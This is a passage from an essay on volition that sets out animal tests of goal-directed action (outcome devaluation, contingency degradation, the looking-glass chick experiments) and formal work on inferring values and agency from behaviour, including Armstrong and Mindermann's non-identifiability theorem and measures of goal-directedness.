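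The theory differs from expected utility in more than notation. A watertight bus would score about 0.11, slightly worse than the bus with a 0.1 chance of wet books, because its forecast matches her preferences less closely. Someone who maximised expected utility and disliked wet books would always take the watertight bus. The results differ because expected free energy also counts information in an option's favour, and an outcome that is certain in advance provides none. This changes how the agent weighs information against what it likes, but what it likes is still distinct from what it thinks will happen.

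The two distributions also respond differently to evidence. If the teacher gets wet every time she walks for a week, she should raise her forecast of getting wet when she walks. She shouldn't conclude that she prefers wet books, or she would start to seek out the rain. Some versions of the theory let agents learn their preferences from what they usually observe, and such an agent can come to prefer whatever it is used to. But this changes its values, and it will act differently from an agent that has only learned to expect bad weather.

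Defenders of active inference can point out that the theory represents both beliefs and preferences as probability distributions, so the brain might need only one kind of machinery for both. Even if it does, the two could still differ, as savings and debts do although a bank records both in pounds. On the theory's account of movement, a person raises her arm because her brain predicts that the arm is up, and her reflexes then make the prediction true. The prediction is false at first, and her senses provide evidence against it. An ordinary belief would be revised in light of that evidence, but this prediction persists and the arm moves until it fits, just as Anscombe's shopper puts back the margarine to make his basket match his list.

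## How are the two conditions tested in animals?

Suppose a hungry rat learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. It may press because it expects a pellet and wants one. Or earlier pellets may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement, so that seeing the lever now triggers the pressing out of habit. Either way, the rat would get plenty of food, and we couldn't tell which explanation was right just by watching it press.

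In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an animal's act intentional. The act must depend on a belief that it causes some outcome (the belief criterion) and on a desire for that outcome (the desire criterion). Heyes and Dickinson (1995) add in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that the belief and the desire must interact rationally. A rat that wants pellets and knows that pressing a lever delivers them doesn't meet this requirement if it would press even without that desire and knowledge.

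The criteria correspond roughly to the two halves of the old analysis, although having a belief about what one act causes requires less than grasping several options. They also face a difficulty that Bennett (1991) describes in *How to read minds in behavior*. We can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we already know what it thinks, and vice versa. Experimenters try to get round this by changing only what the animal wants or only what it thinks.

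### The two tests

For the belief criterion, experimenters use a procedure called contingency degradation. They train the rat to press for pellets, and then start delivering pellets when it isn't pressing as well. Pressing pays as often as before. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes the test with two probabilities, the chance of the outcome $O$ when the animal performs the action $A$ and its chance when the animal doesn't. The difference between them is what the action contributes:

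$$\Delta P = p(O \mid A) - p(O \mid \text{no } A).$$

Suppose a pellet arrives with a probability of 0.05 in any second in which the rat presses a lever, and no pellets arrive otherwise. Pressing then adds 0.05 to the rat's chance of food. If free pellets begin to arrive with a probability of 0.05 in the seconds without a press, pressing adds nothing, and a rat that has learned what its presses do will stop. If the free pellets arrive with a probability of 0.1, pressing lowers the rat's chance of food, and it should stop even sooner. A rat that presses out of habit would carry on for much longer, because the lever is still there and pressing still brings pellets as often as before.

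A rat might also press less because the free food has filled it up or keeps it busy at the tray. Researchers deal with this by using two actions and two foods. *Controlling one's world* describes a version in which marmosets learned to earn one juice with one action and a different juice with another. On some test days the free juice matched the one the marmoset was working for, and on others it was the other juice. If free juice is merely distracting, its flavour shouldn't matter. The marmosets cut back more when the free juice matched what the action earned, so the experimenters counted them as goal-directed.

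The test for the desire criterion is outcome devaluation. In the usual form, which *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes, it has three phases:

1. In separate sessions, the rat learns to press one lever for food pellets and another for a sugar solution.
2. The experimenter lets it eat as many pellets as it likes, until it has had enough of them.
3. The rat then has both levers in front of it for the first time, and neither delivers anything.

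A goal-directed rat presses the sugar lever more. It has never chosen between the two levers before, so it can't have learned this preference by trying them. It has to combine what it learned in the first phase with what changed in the second. A rat acting from habit presses the levers as it did in training, because they still look the same.

The levers deliver nothing in the third phase because even a habit weakens if it keeps leading to something unpleasant. If the pellets kept coming, a rat could learn during the test to press the pellet lever less, and its behaviour would not show what it had expected beforehand.

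Anthony Dickinson and Christopher Adams reported the first experiment of this kind in 1981, using illness instead of a full stomach. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then gave some of them pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats ate the pellets and were made ill at separate times. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the first group pressed less than the second in a later test, when the lever delivered no pellets. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

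Devaluation can also affect behaviour without any belief about what the act causes. A lever that has always stood near food may excite a hungry rat, and may excite it less once the food has lost its appeal. *Actions and Habits (2018)* therefore requires the change in behaviour to depend on what the animal has learned about its action and the outcome. One way to check this is to have the animal perform both actions on the same object. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals* describes a version for people, in which participants use a joystick to tilt a vending machine left for one product and right for another. The experimenter then tells them that one product is worth fewer credits. The machine looks the same whichever way they are about to tilt it, so the sight of it can't explain why they favour one direction.

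### Chasing the food away

Approaching food looks like a clear case of acting for a goal. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested whether it is, using forty hungry four-day-old cockerel chicks in a narrow alley with a familiar food cup. Whenever a chick moved, a motor moved the cup in the same direction. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If such a chick was 10 cm from the cup and walked 10 cm towards it, the cup ended up 20 cm away. If it walked 10 cm away from the cup, the cup caught up with it. For the other chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it further than usual.

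Each chick had a hundred trials over ten days, with a minute per trial to reach the food. The chicks that could reach it by walking further succeeded on 94 per cent of trials if their whole visible surroundings moved with the cup, and on 99 per cent if the cup moved alone. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup succeeded on 22 and 35 per cent, respectively. They kept chasing the cup down the alley. When Hershberger turned the motor off, they reached the food on almost every trial, so they weren't weak or lacking appetite.

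Heyes and Dickinson take this as evidence that chicks' approach to food doesn't depend on a belief that approaching will get it. A few days of driving the cup away should have corrected such a belief. An experiment by Woodruff and Starr (1978), *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, supports this reading. They force-fed chicks from hatching, so nothing in the birds' experience could have taught them that approaching brings food. The chicks still approached a lighted key that signalled food and made feeding movements at it, even though the training was meant to withhold food when they did.

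Hershberger instead concluded from his results that a chick selects what it wants to see, the cup getting larger, and that its muscles then work automatically to produce that sight. On this account, the chick fails when the alley reverses the usual effect of walking because it can select a goal but not the movements needed to reach it. This would make the chick nearly the opposite of a perfect forecaster who doesn't care how things turn out, because it wants the food but that desire isn't connected to any flexible grasp of what its movements do.

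One chick did much better, getting the food on 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the wall, stretched its neck to look at a piece of shiny tape fixed above the cup, and stepped sideways until the tape was straight ahead. Then it lowered its head and ate. It probably hadn't understood how the alley worked, because whenever it lowered its head too early and saw the cup out of reach, it chased the cup like the others.

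In their 1995 paper, Heyes and Dickinson also describe a single pigeon's record. A small light had always come on before food, and the pigeon had begun to peck it, as pigeons do. The experimenters then withheld the food on any trial in which the pigeon pecked. At first it pecked on every trial and got no food, so the light stopped signalling food and the pecking died away. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the light again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in forty trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

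The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that about 30 per cent of approaches to the food bowl succeeded, which might be enough to maintain a belief that approaching works. That explanation doesn't fit the pigeon. If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, then a run of trials in which it was fed without pecking should have weakened the belief. Instead, those trials started it pecking again. This reply is a weaker defence of Heyes and Dickinson's claim about the chicks, because a chick that sometimes reaches the cup by turning towards it at the last moment has some evidence that turning works. When the cup moved alone and twice as far as the chick, each chick first got better at reaching it and then got worse, but Hershberger attributes this to a conflict between going to the tape and going to the cup.

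### From action to habit

Rats trained to press a lever for food pass both tests early in training. Balleine reports that they respond to changes in what pressing causes and in what the result is worth to them. With enough practice, they stop responding to either. A rat that is full of pellets will then keep pressing the pellet lever, and the pressing looks the same as before. So whether a rat has chosen to press depends on how the pressing comes about, and the same rat may press by choice early in training and out of habit later.

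Experiments on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, suggest that a well-practised rat still knows what the lever is for. When researchers temporarily switch off the outer part of the striatum's upper region in rats that have pressed for a long time, the rats immediately become sensitive to devaluation again. Switching off the inner part turns goal-directed pressing into habit. Balleine infers that the goal-directed and habitual processes both run all the time and compete for control. If that's right, the practised rat still has the knowledge and the preference, but neither affects what it does. A defender of the sufficiency claim therefore has to say more than that a chooser has both capacities, since the rat that presses out of habit has them too.

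Rats can also switch back without surgery. If the lever begins to deliver something unpleasant, a rat that was pressing out of habit soon brings the pressing under control. Balleine compares this to a driver cruising along without much thought who sees a police car in the mirror and starts paying attention to everything she does, even if she was within the speed limit.

*Actions and Habits* proposes that practice has this effect because the strength of the rat's belief depends on how closely its rate of pressing and its rate of reward have recently varied together. A rat that presses at the same rate every day has little chance to notice what happens when it presses less, so the belief fades. A rat with two levers keeps switching between them, which gives it fresh evidence about both. The theory predicts that training with a choice will affect how sensitive animals are to devaluation. On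 this theory, real alternatives help keep an act goal-directed, whether or not the rat thinks of them as alternatives.

This theory conflicts slightly with the evidence from the striatum, because a rat whose belief had faded completely couldn't become goal-directed as soon as a brain region was switched off. But the belief might weaken without disappearing, and still be strong enough to guide the rat once the habit no longer controls its behavior.

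### Finding out what one wants

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* reports on rats trained while hungry to perform one action for pellets and another for a sugar solution. When the rats are thirsty instead, they perform the second action more only if they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Hunger works similarly. Rats that learned to press for food while hungry don't immediately press less when they are full, and rats trained while full don't immediately press more when they are hungry. They have to eat the food in their new state first.

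The desire that moves a rat to press a lever for sugar water differs from its bodily need. The rat needs water as soon as it becomes thirsty, but it has to learn that sugar water is good in that state by tasting it while thirsty. Psychologists call this incentive learning. The rat's pressing depends on a stored estimate of what the solution is worth, and that estimate can be out of date. The requirement that an animal value outcomes therefore means more than that it has drives.

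It also shows how easily a devaluation test can mislead. Heyes and Dickinson point out that a researcher who made rats thirsty and saw no change in their behaviour would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that the behaviour wasn't intentional. The rats were acting on what they wanted, but making them thirsty hadn't changed what that was.

Robert Rescorla did not find tasting necessary. In the early 1990s he made rats ill once after they had consumed either pellets or sucrose, and they later did less of the action that had earned that food, even though he hadn't let them taste it again. Balleine and colleagues noticed that Rescorla's rats could take the food directly, whereas their own rats had to press a lever and then push a panel to reach it. They suspected that the need for tasting depended on how close an action came to the food.

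In one experiment, sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Straight afterwards, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The rest received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar on offer, the first group performed the second action less often than the other rats, but the groups did not differ in how often they performed the first. In another experiment, letting the rats taste the sugar again after the illness made them perform the first action less often but did not affect the second.

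Balleine and colleagues conclude that devaluation affects the two actions for different reasons. The action next to the food depends on a reaction to signals of food, which illness can weaken directly. The earlier action depends on the food's value as the rat has experienced it. This is a reasonable way to reconcile the results, and it means that a fall in responding after devaluation isn't always good evidence of a desire in the relevant sense. Actions further removed from the food provide better evidence.

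The experiment also confirms the need to withhold reward during the test. When the rats could earn the sugar again, those that had been ill straight after drinking it soon cut back on both actions. An experimenter who used only that session would have missed the difference between the two actions.

### Losing one capacity and keeping the other

If the two conditions are distinct, an animal could lose its grasp of what its acts cause but keep its sense of what the results are worth, or the reverse. The best-known evidence comes from damage to the insular cortex, part of which processes taste. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1998 that rats with this damage were less sensitive to devaluation but responded normally to contingency degradation (reported in Schreiner, Renteria and Gremel, 2019, *Fractionating the all or none definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making*). The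 rats still knew which action brought which food, since they cut back on an action when it no longer affected whether they got the food, but they kept working for a food they had just eaten their fill of.

A later study by Balleine and Dickinson (2000), *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, shows more clearly what the rats had lost. Rats with the damage learned to press levers and pull chains for food as easily as other rats did. The damage reduced the effect of devaluation only when the test was run without food. When food was present, they worked less for the food they had already eaten, as healthy rats do. It seems they could tell by tasting a food that they had had enough of it, but couldn't use that fact when there was nothing to taste. That is a loss of memory for value, which is narrower than a loss of valuing. It still supports the distinctness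 claim, because the rats' knowledge of their actions stayed the same while the influence of value on those actions changed.

The reverse case is harder to produce with these tests. A rat that didn't know which lever brought the pellets would have no reason to avoid that lever after eating its fill, so it would also fail the devaluation test, however little it wanted another pellet. Balleine describes rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, that fail both tests. They might have lost the knowledge or be unable to use it. Schreiner and colleagues warn against relying on one test for a related reason. If Balleine and Dickinson had run only the devaluation test in 1998, the insular cortex would have looked essential for goal-directed action, and if they had run only the other test, it would have looked irrelevant.

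A third way to fail is to have the causal knowledge and the values but be unable to combine them, as *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* points out. Balleine reports an apparent example. People with schizophrenia could describe what each of their actions immediately led to, and they rated the outcomes much as healthy volunteers did, yet devaluing an outcome had far less effect on what they did. Like the case of the practised rat, this is a problem for a simple version of the sufficiency claim. But Balleine's group also found that people with long-standing schizophrenia were slow to revise their judgements about what causes what, so their knowledge may have been less secure than their descriptions suggested.

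Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain, affects people's preferences more directly. In a 2007 study, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah asked people which thing they liked better in each of many pairs. Most people are fairly consistent, but those with ventromedial damage more often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. They did as well as others at comparing things by appearance, so they weren't just confused by the questions. This is good evidence that ranking things by value takes more than perceiving and comparing them. The study is less informative about the grasp of alternatives, because the participants didn't have to work out what would follow from their answers.

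### How fair are the tests?

One of Allen and Bekoff's broader objections to the 1990 criteria was that no experiment can test a single belief in isolation. A rat that keeps pressing after devaluation may not be acting on beliefs and desires, or it may be acting on a belief that nobody thought of, such as that pressing will bring some other food. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and say that they never meant any one experiment to be decisive. They worry more about attributing beliefs and desires too readily, as people do when they explain the behaviour of pets, and even of sunflowers turning to the light. If every failed test can be explained away, nothing can count against such explanations, so passing a test is only weak evidence for them.

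Allen and Bekoff also thought the tests paid too little attention to how animals live and what they evolved to do. In *Cognitive Ethology*, Bekoff and Allen (1997) explain that biologists who study animal minds prefer conditions close to the ones in which natural selection shaped the behaviour. Wild chicks, for example, don't encounter food that moves away at twice their own speed. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the tests need unnatural conditions. Natural selection has already fitted animals' behaviour to their normal surroundings, so even an automatic response looks sensible there. We can find out whether an animal is responding to the effects of an act only when the act stops having its usual effects.

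The reply is convincing about what passing the test shows, but failing it is harder to interpret. People also do badly when they see their movements reversed. When someone tries to draw a star while watching her hand in a mirror, her pencil goes the wrong way, even though she knows what the mirror does and wants to draw the star. She still has beliefs, but something more automatic controls her hand. The chicks' failure should be read in the same way. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria apply to particular acts, and a chick or a rat may perform some acts that are guided by beliefs and others that are automatic.

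A third objection concerned states such as a predator's "search image" of its prey or a bee's map of the area round its hive. Allen and Bekoff suggested that such a state might be a genuine representation even if the behaviour it produces fails the tests. Heyes and Dickinson don't rule this out, but they argue that if a state doesn't lead to behaviour that makes sense given what it represents, we can't easily distinguish it from a state that represents nothing. Someone interested in representation in general might resist this argument. The dispute matters less for volition, because a representation that makes no rational difference to what the animal does can't be part of how it chooses.

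Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, thinks it is a mistake to settle on a definition before doing the experiments. Early chemists would have gone wrong if they had defined gold by its colour and hardness, because they didn't yet know what gold was. One question he suggests is whether an animal can discover that its own perceptions are misleading. He gives an anecdote about low-ranking male vervet monkeys, which are rougher with an infant when they can't see its mother watching. After a few experiences with a one-way mirror, through which the mother could see them, some males spent more time inspecting the mirror than dealing with the infant. If this behaviour holds up, it suggests that a monkey can tell the difference between seeming to be unwatched and being unwatched. The devaluation test doesn't measure this ability to detect misleading perceptions, although a representation has to be something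 that can be wrong.

These results also don't show that a rat could use what it knows about levers in other settings. But Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that an animal can have reasons for what it does within one narrow setting without having concepts that it can apply generally. The old analysis requires a chooser to understand only what it could do now, so a rat that is rational only about levers could still choose between them.

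### Does the rat represent its options?

A rat that passes both tests represents at least one act and its result, and favours the result, but it may not represent options. When it leaves the pellet lever for the sugar lever, it may be comparing the two. Or it may just have a separate tendency to press each lever, and devaluation has weakened the one for the pellet lever. Either way, it would press the sugar lever more. In the second case, the rat is like Hobbes's deliberator, whose will is its strongest appetite at the moment of action.

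Contingency degradation provides better evidence on this point, though psychologists usually present it as a test of causal belief. A press brings food exactly as often as before, and the experimenter changes only what happens if the rat *doesn't* press. The rat then presses less, so whether it presses depends partly on what would happen if it didn't. We have the same grounds for saying that someone lying in bed represents staying there as an option, so there is some reason to say that the rat represents not pressing as one.

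The claim isn't secure, however, because the rat might keep a single running estimate of how much pressing contributes to getting food, which is what $\Delta P$ measures, and never represent holding back. The theory in *Actions and Habits* is of roughly this kind, since it bases the rat's belief on one correlation between pressing and food. To rule it out, we would need to know whether the rat separately tracks what follows from pressing and from not pressing. One test would be to make only the free food more or less valuable to the rat.

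Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, seem to provide more direct evidence. Many of its neurons fire when a rat is in a particular place, so researchers can use their activity to work out which place the rat's brain is representing. Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that when rats paused at a fork in a maze, this activity represented places ahead of them, first along one path and then along the other. In 2020 Kenneth Kay and colleagues found that as rats ran towards a fork, the activity could alternate about eight times a second between the path they then took and the one they didn't.

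This activity may not mean that the rats were thinking over their options. In 2025 Abraham Vollan and colleagues found that activity in this part of the brain regularly sweeps out to the left and right of a moving rat, on alternate cycles, even when there is no fork. In some neurons, the sweeps reached places beyond walls where the rat had never been and couldn't go, so it probably wasn't considering going there. The sweeps may map whatever lies nearby, which at a fork would include both paths.

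The two ideas are compatible, because a rat could use a general-purpose map to look ahead along its options. To show that it does, experimenters would have to change the brain activity that represents one path, or what the rat expects to find there, and see whether this changed its choice. None of these three recording studies did that, so they show that a rat's brain represents places it could go, but not that the rat treats going there as something it could do.

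## Can understanding and valuing be told apart from behaviour alone?

When experimenters let a rat eat pellets until it is full, they assume they have changed what it wants but not what it thinks the lever does. They can't check this just by watching the rat because, as Bennett points out, they can infer what it wants from its behaviour only if they already know what it thinks, and vice versa. Suppose an animal screams whenever an eagle flies over. It may want its companions to be safe and think screaming will protect them. But it would also scream if it wanted to eat the eagle and thought a scream would make the eagle fall dead.

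Bennett gives two principled reasons for rejecting explanations like the last one. First, we can connect an animal's beliefs to its surroundings if we know what it is sensitive to. Screams don't kill eagles, so we have no reason to think the animal believes they do. Second, we can assume that its desires stay roughly the same over time unless something we know about, such as a large meal, has changed them. An animal whose basic desires kept changing without any outward sign would be unpredictable, and Bennett thinks that, because of evolution, no such animals exist.

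The same trade-off affects people who choose perfectly rationally. Walking was worth −3 to the teacher when she put the chance of rain at 0.8 and valued a wet walk at −5 and a dry one at +5. If she put the chance at 0.5 and valued a wet walk at −8 and a dry one at +2, walking would be worth (0.5 × −8) + (0.5 × 2), which is also −3, so she would still take the bus. To decide between the two descriptions, we need other evidence, such as that she has read the forecast and trusts it.

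Bennett's safeguards work only if the animal does what it thinks will get it what it wants. Without that assumption, even simple behaviour has several explanations. Suppose a system always takes A when we offer it A or B. It might value A at 1 and B at 0, and take whichever it values more. It might value B at 1 and A at 0, and take whichever it values less. Or it might follow a fixed rule, "take A", and value nothing. Watching it take A more times would not show us which explanation is right.

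### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person's behaviour by a policy $\pi$, which gives the action she takes in each state she could be in. Her values are a reward function $R$, which gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy. It covers everything that connects her values to her behaviour, including her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs, so what she understands about her options belongs to $p$. A pair $(p, R)$ fits her behaviour if

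$$p(R) = \pi.$$

The theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$, which proves the theorem. So a person's behaviour alone is compatible with her having any values.

The explanations of the system that always takes A correspond to three pairs that exist for every policy:

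- The fixed rule is $(p_\pi, 0)$. The planner $p_\pi$ returns $\pi$ whatever the rewards are, and the rewards are all 0.
- The maximiser is $(p_g, R_\pi)$. The reward function $R_\pi$ gives 1 to whatever the system in fact does and 0 to everything else, and the planner $p_g$ picks the action with the highest reward.
- The minimiser is $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. It reverses all the rewards and picks the action with the lowest.

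Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, and then act on their behalf. They use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so watching her can't rule that one out.

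### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A planner that ignores a person's values looks contrived, and scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask which pairs are simplest. They measure the complexity $K$ of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Anyone who has a pair $(p, R)$ can get the policy from it by applying $p$ to $R$, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. And anyone who has the policy can turn it into the fixed-rule pair by adding a short instruction to ignore the rewards. If we disregard the few extra instructions, then for every pair that fits,

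$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) \;\le\; K(p, R).$$

The fixed rule is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. So are the maximiser and the minimiser, because a short program can also build them from the policy. The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair had a very short name. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

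Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would recognise as correct is more complex than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To describe a shopper like this correctly, we have to separate the part of her offer for a bottle of wine that reflects what the wine is worth to her from the part that reflects the number. Her policy includes the offer but not this division. People from different cultures divide behaviour into aims and mistakes differently, and the same person may do so differently on different occasions, so the division seems to require extra information. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but even if the correct pair were exactly as simple as the fixed rule, simplicity would give us no reason to prefer it.

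The minimiser is a less serious rival than it looks, because a system that takes A for its lower number still values A in the thin sense. It has the same values as the maximiser but gives lower numbers to the options it values more. This answer depends on a small assumption about rationality already in the definition, that nothing can value a thing and always be moved away from it. The answer also doesn't help with the fixed rule.

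Bennett uses simplicity in a way that the theorem doesn't rule out. He thinks it is good advice to always attribute as little thought to an animal as its behaviour allows, as a popular rule says we should, only where most minds happen to be simple. But if an animal gives the same call in dozens of situations that look, sound and smell different, and all they have in common is that they are evidence of a predator nearby, then the simplest description of when it calls has to mention predators. Bennett takes this as evidence that the animal thinks a predator is near. Armstrong and Mindermann's fixed-rule pair is compatible with this description, because it puts the shortest program for the animal's behaviour inside the planner, and that program may well include a step that detects predators. Simplicity can therefore be some guide to what the program contains, but not to which part of it we should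 call the animal's values.

### Systems that would act differently

Another approach is to ask what a system would do if its actions had different effects. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

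Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it steps with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Stepping right therefore gives the mouse a (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70 chance of cheese, and stepping left a 0.30 chance. If we change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change should step left. It should also step left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way.

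Kenton and colleagues can also distinguish what the mouse wants from the means it uses to get it. Suppose we change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If it still responds, it cares about the position itself.

These tests exclude anything that takes A whatever happens, but not something that follows a longer rule. The mouse's best step depends only on whether it usually goes where it steps on the ice and on which side the cheese usually is, so four instructions cover every case in which one step is better than the other. A mouse that followed those instructions would adapt just as well even if it had no interest in cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system.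 But their proof assumes that every agent in the system maximises its expected utility after each change, which is the assumption about rationality that Armstrong and Mindermann show we need.

The definition's answer also depends on how much we count as part of the system. If we alter a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of a trained policy that has stopped learning. By this reasoning, Hershberger's chicks, which kept chasing a food cup that moved away from them, might count as agents only if we included the evolution of chicks.

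*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) divides the definition into three conditions: acting towards an objective, representing how actions are related to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. Requiring a representation is stricter than Kenton and colleagues' wording, and the mouse with four instructions would arguably fail, though we couldn't tell by watching it. Miehling and colleagues also say that agency in this sense is freedom to choose the means to a goal that is already specified, so meeting the conditions is better evidence of a grasp of consequences than of valuing.

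### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and steps one way or the other. The supposed goal is a utility function $U$ that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse with that goal, in situation $s$, takes action $d$ with probability

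$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}}.$$

The number $\beta$ says how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If it is 0, the mouse moves at random, and the higher it is, the more often the mouse takes the better action. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the real mouse best. For a choice between $n$ actions,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

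If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best $\beta$ is $\log 2$, and the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, the score is 0.69, the highest possible with two actions. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, and no $\beta$ predicts its steps better than chance, so it scores 0. The measure can therefore distinguish following the cheese from a fixed habit of going left.

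The score can't distinguish pursuing the cheese from avoiding it, because a mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance could fix this. A harder problem is that the left-going mouse scores 0.69 if we take its goal to be going left. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest score for the goal of doing what it does, just as the reward function $R_\pi$ fits every policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving the system's own actions out of the goals they consider, so the score depends on which goals we think to test.

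One of their experiments shows that a high score can point to the wrong goal. They calculated the best policy for reaching a target area on a small grid with a cliff and a gusty wind, and repeated this as they widened the target from one square to four. As the target grew, the score for the real goal fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the highest score they found across all possible goals stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest squares of the target and so looked as if they were aiming only at those.

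### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, draw a more radical conclusion from problems like these. They argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference, meaning a set of choices that the observer makes. An agent, on the account they start from, has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. They think each of these depends on the frame:

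- A person using a stick can be one system with the stick or separate from it, depending on what she is doing.
- What counts as the source of an action depends on which variables we include in our causal model. Kenton and colleagues say something similar about their own method.
- Any behaviour is optimal for a system that values everything at zero, because nothing it could do would be better. And we can describe a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees.
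- A rule that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical, and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to future work. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if Abel and colleagues are right, agency is a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. This inference is hasty, because a passenger's speed also depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, yet it is objective once we have said which. However, physicists can convert one speed into the other, and Abel and colleagues provide no such rule for agency.

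Kagan and colleagues propose that an agent's rules for processing information must themselves change as a result of its own activity. Abel and colleagues' point about adapting applies here too. If a fixed procedure makes the changes, one unchanging rule that responds to the system's whole history describes the system just as accurately. Kagan and colleagues can reply that their condition concerns how the system works inside, but then behaviour alone cannot show that the system meets it.

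The argument about goals has a bigger gap. Every system's behaviour fits a reward function that is zero everywhere, so we can't identify a system's values from its behaviour alone. That would leave the observer to decide what the system values only if valuing were nothing more than behaviour. On the definition used here, valuing must help to explain what a system does, so two systems could behave identically and have different values.

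### What an experiment adds

The theorem covers experiments as well as passive observation, because it assumes that we know the whole policy, including what the system would do in any situation an experimenter could set up. The states can also include the system's entire history, so a rat's policy specifies what it would do on first facing two levers after eating its fill of pellets. If the rat turns to the sugar lever, its behaviour is consistent with a desire for sugar, but also with a fixed rule that specifies that response. If we knew that the rat was perfectly rational, we could infer its values, apart from the zero and unit of the scale, by observing it in enough different environments. But we don't know how rational it is.

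Devaluation tests are still informative because they rule out the short rule "press the pellet lever". A longer rule would need an entry for a situation the rat had never met, and it is hard to see how the rat could have acquired one. This is good reason to think that the rat combined what it knew with what it wanted. But the inference relies on a premise about how rats acquire their responses, and we may have no such premise for an unfamiliar system, or for one whose designer could have put the entry there.

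We can infer what an agent understands from its behaviour if we assume that it is good at pursuing what it values. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a simulated doctor who treats patients with diseases that we can't observe directly. If we change which diseases the patients have and record how the doctor's treatments adapt, we can work out how common the diseases are and how they affect each other. Our answer is exact if the doctor always chooses the best treatment, and we can usually get the causal structure right even if she falls well short of that.

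Researchers who infer values from behaviour usually assume that people tend to choose what is better for them but make random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that many mistakes aren't random. For example, someone who regularly underestimates how long it takes to get to work will look as if she likes being late. Yet people often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone.

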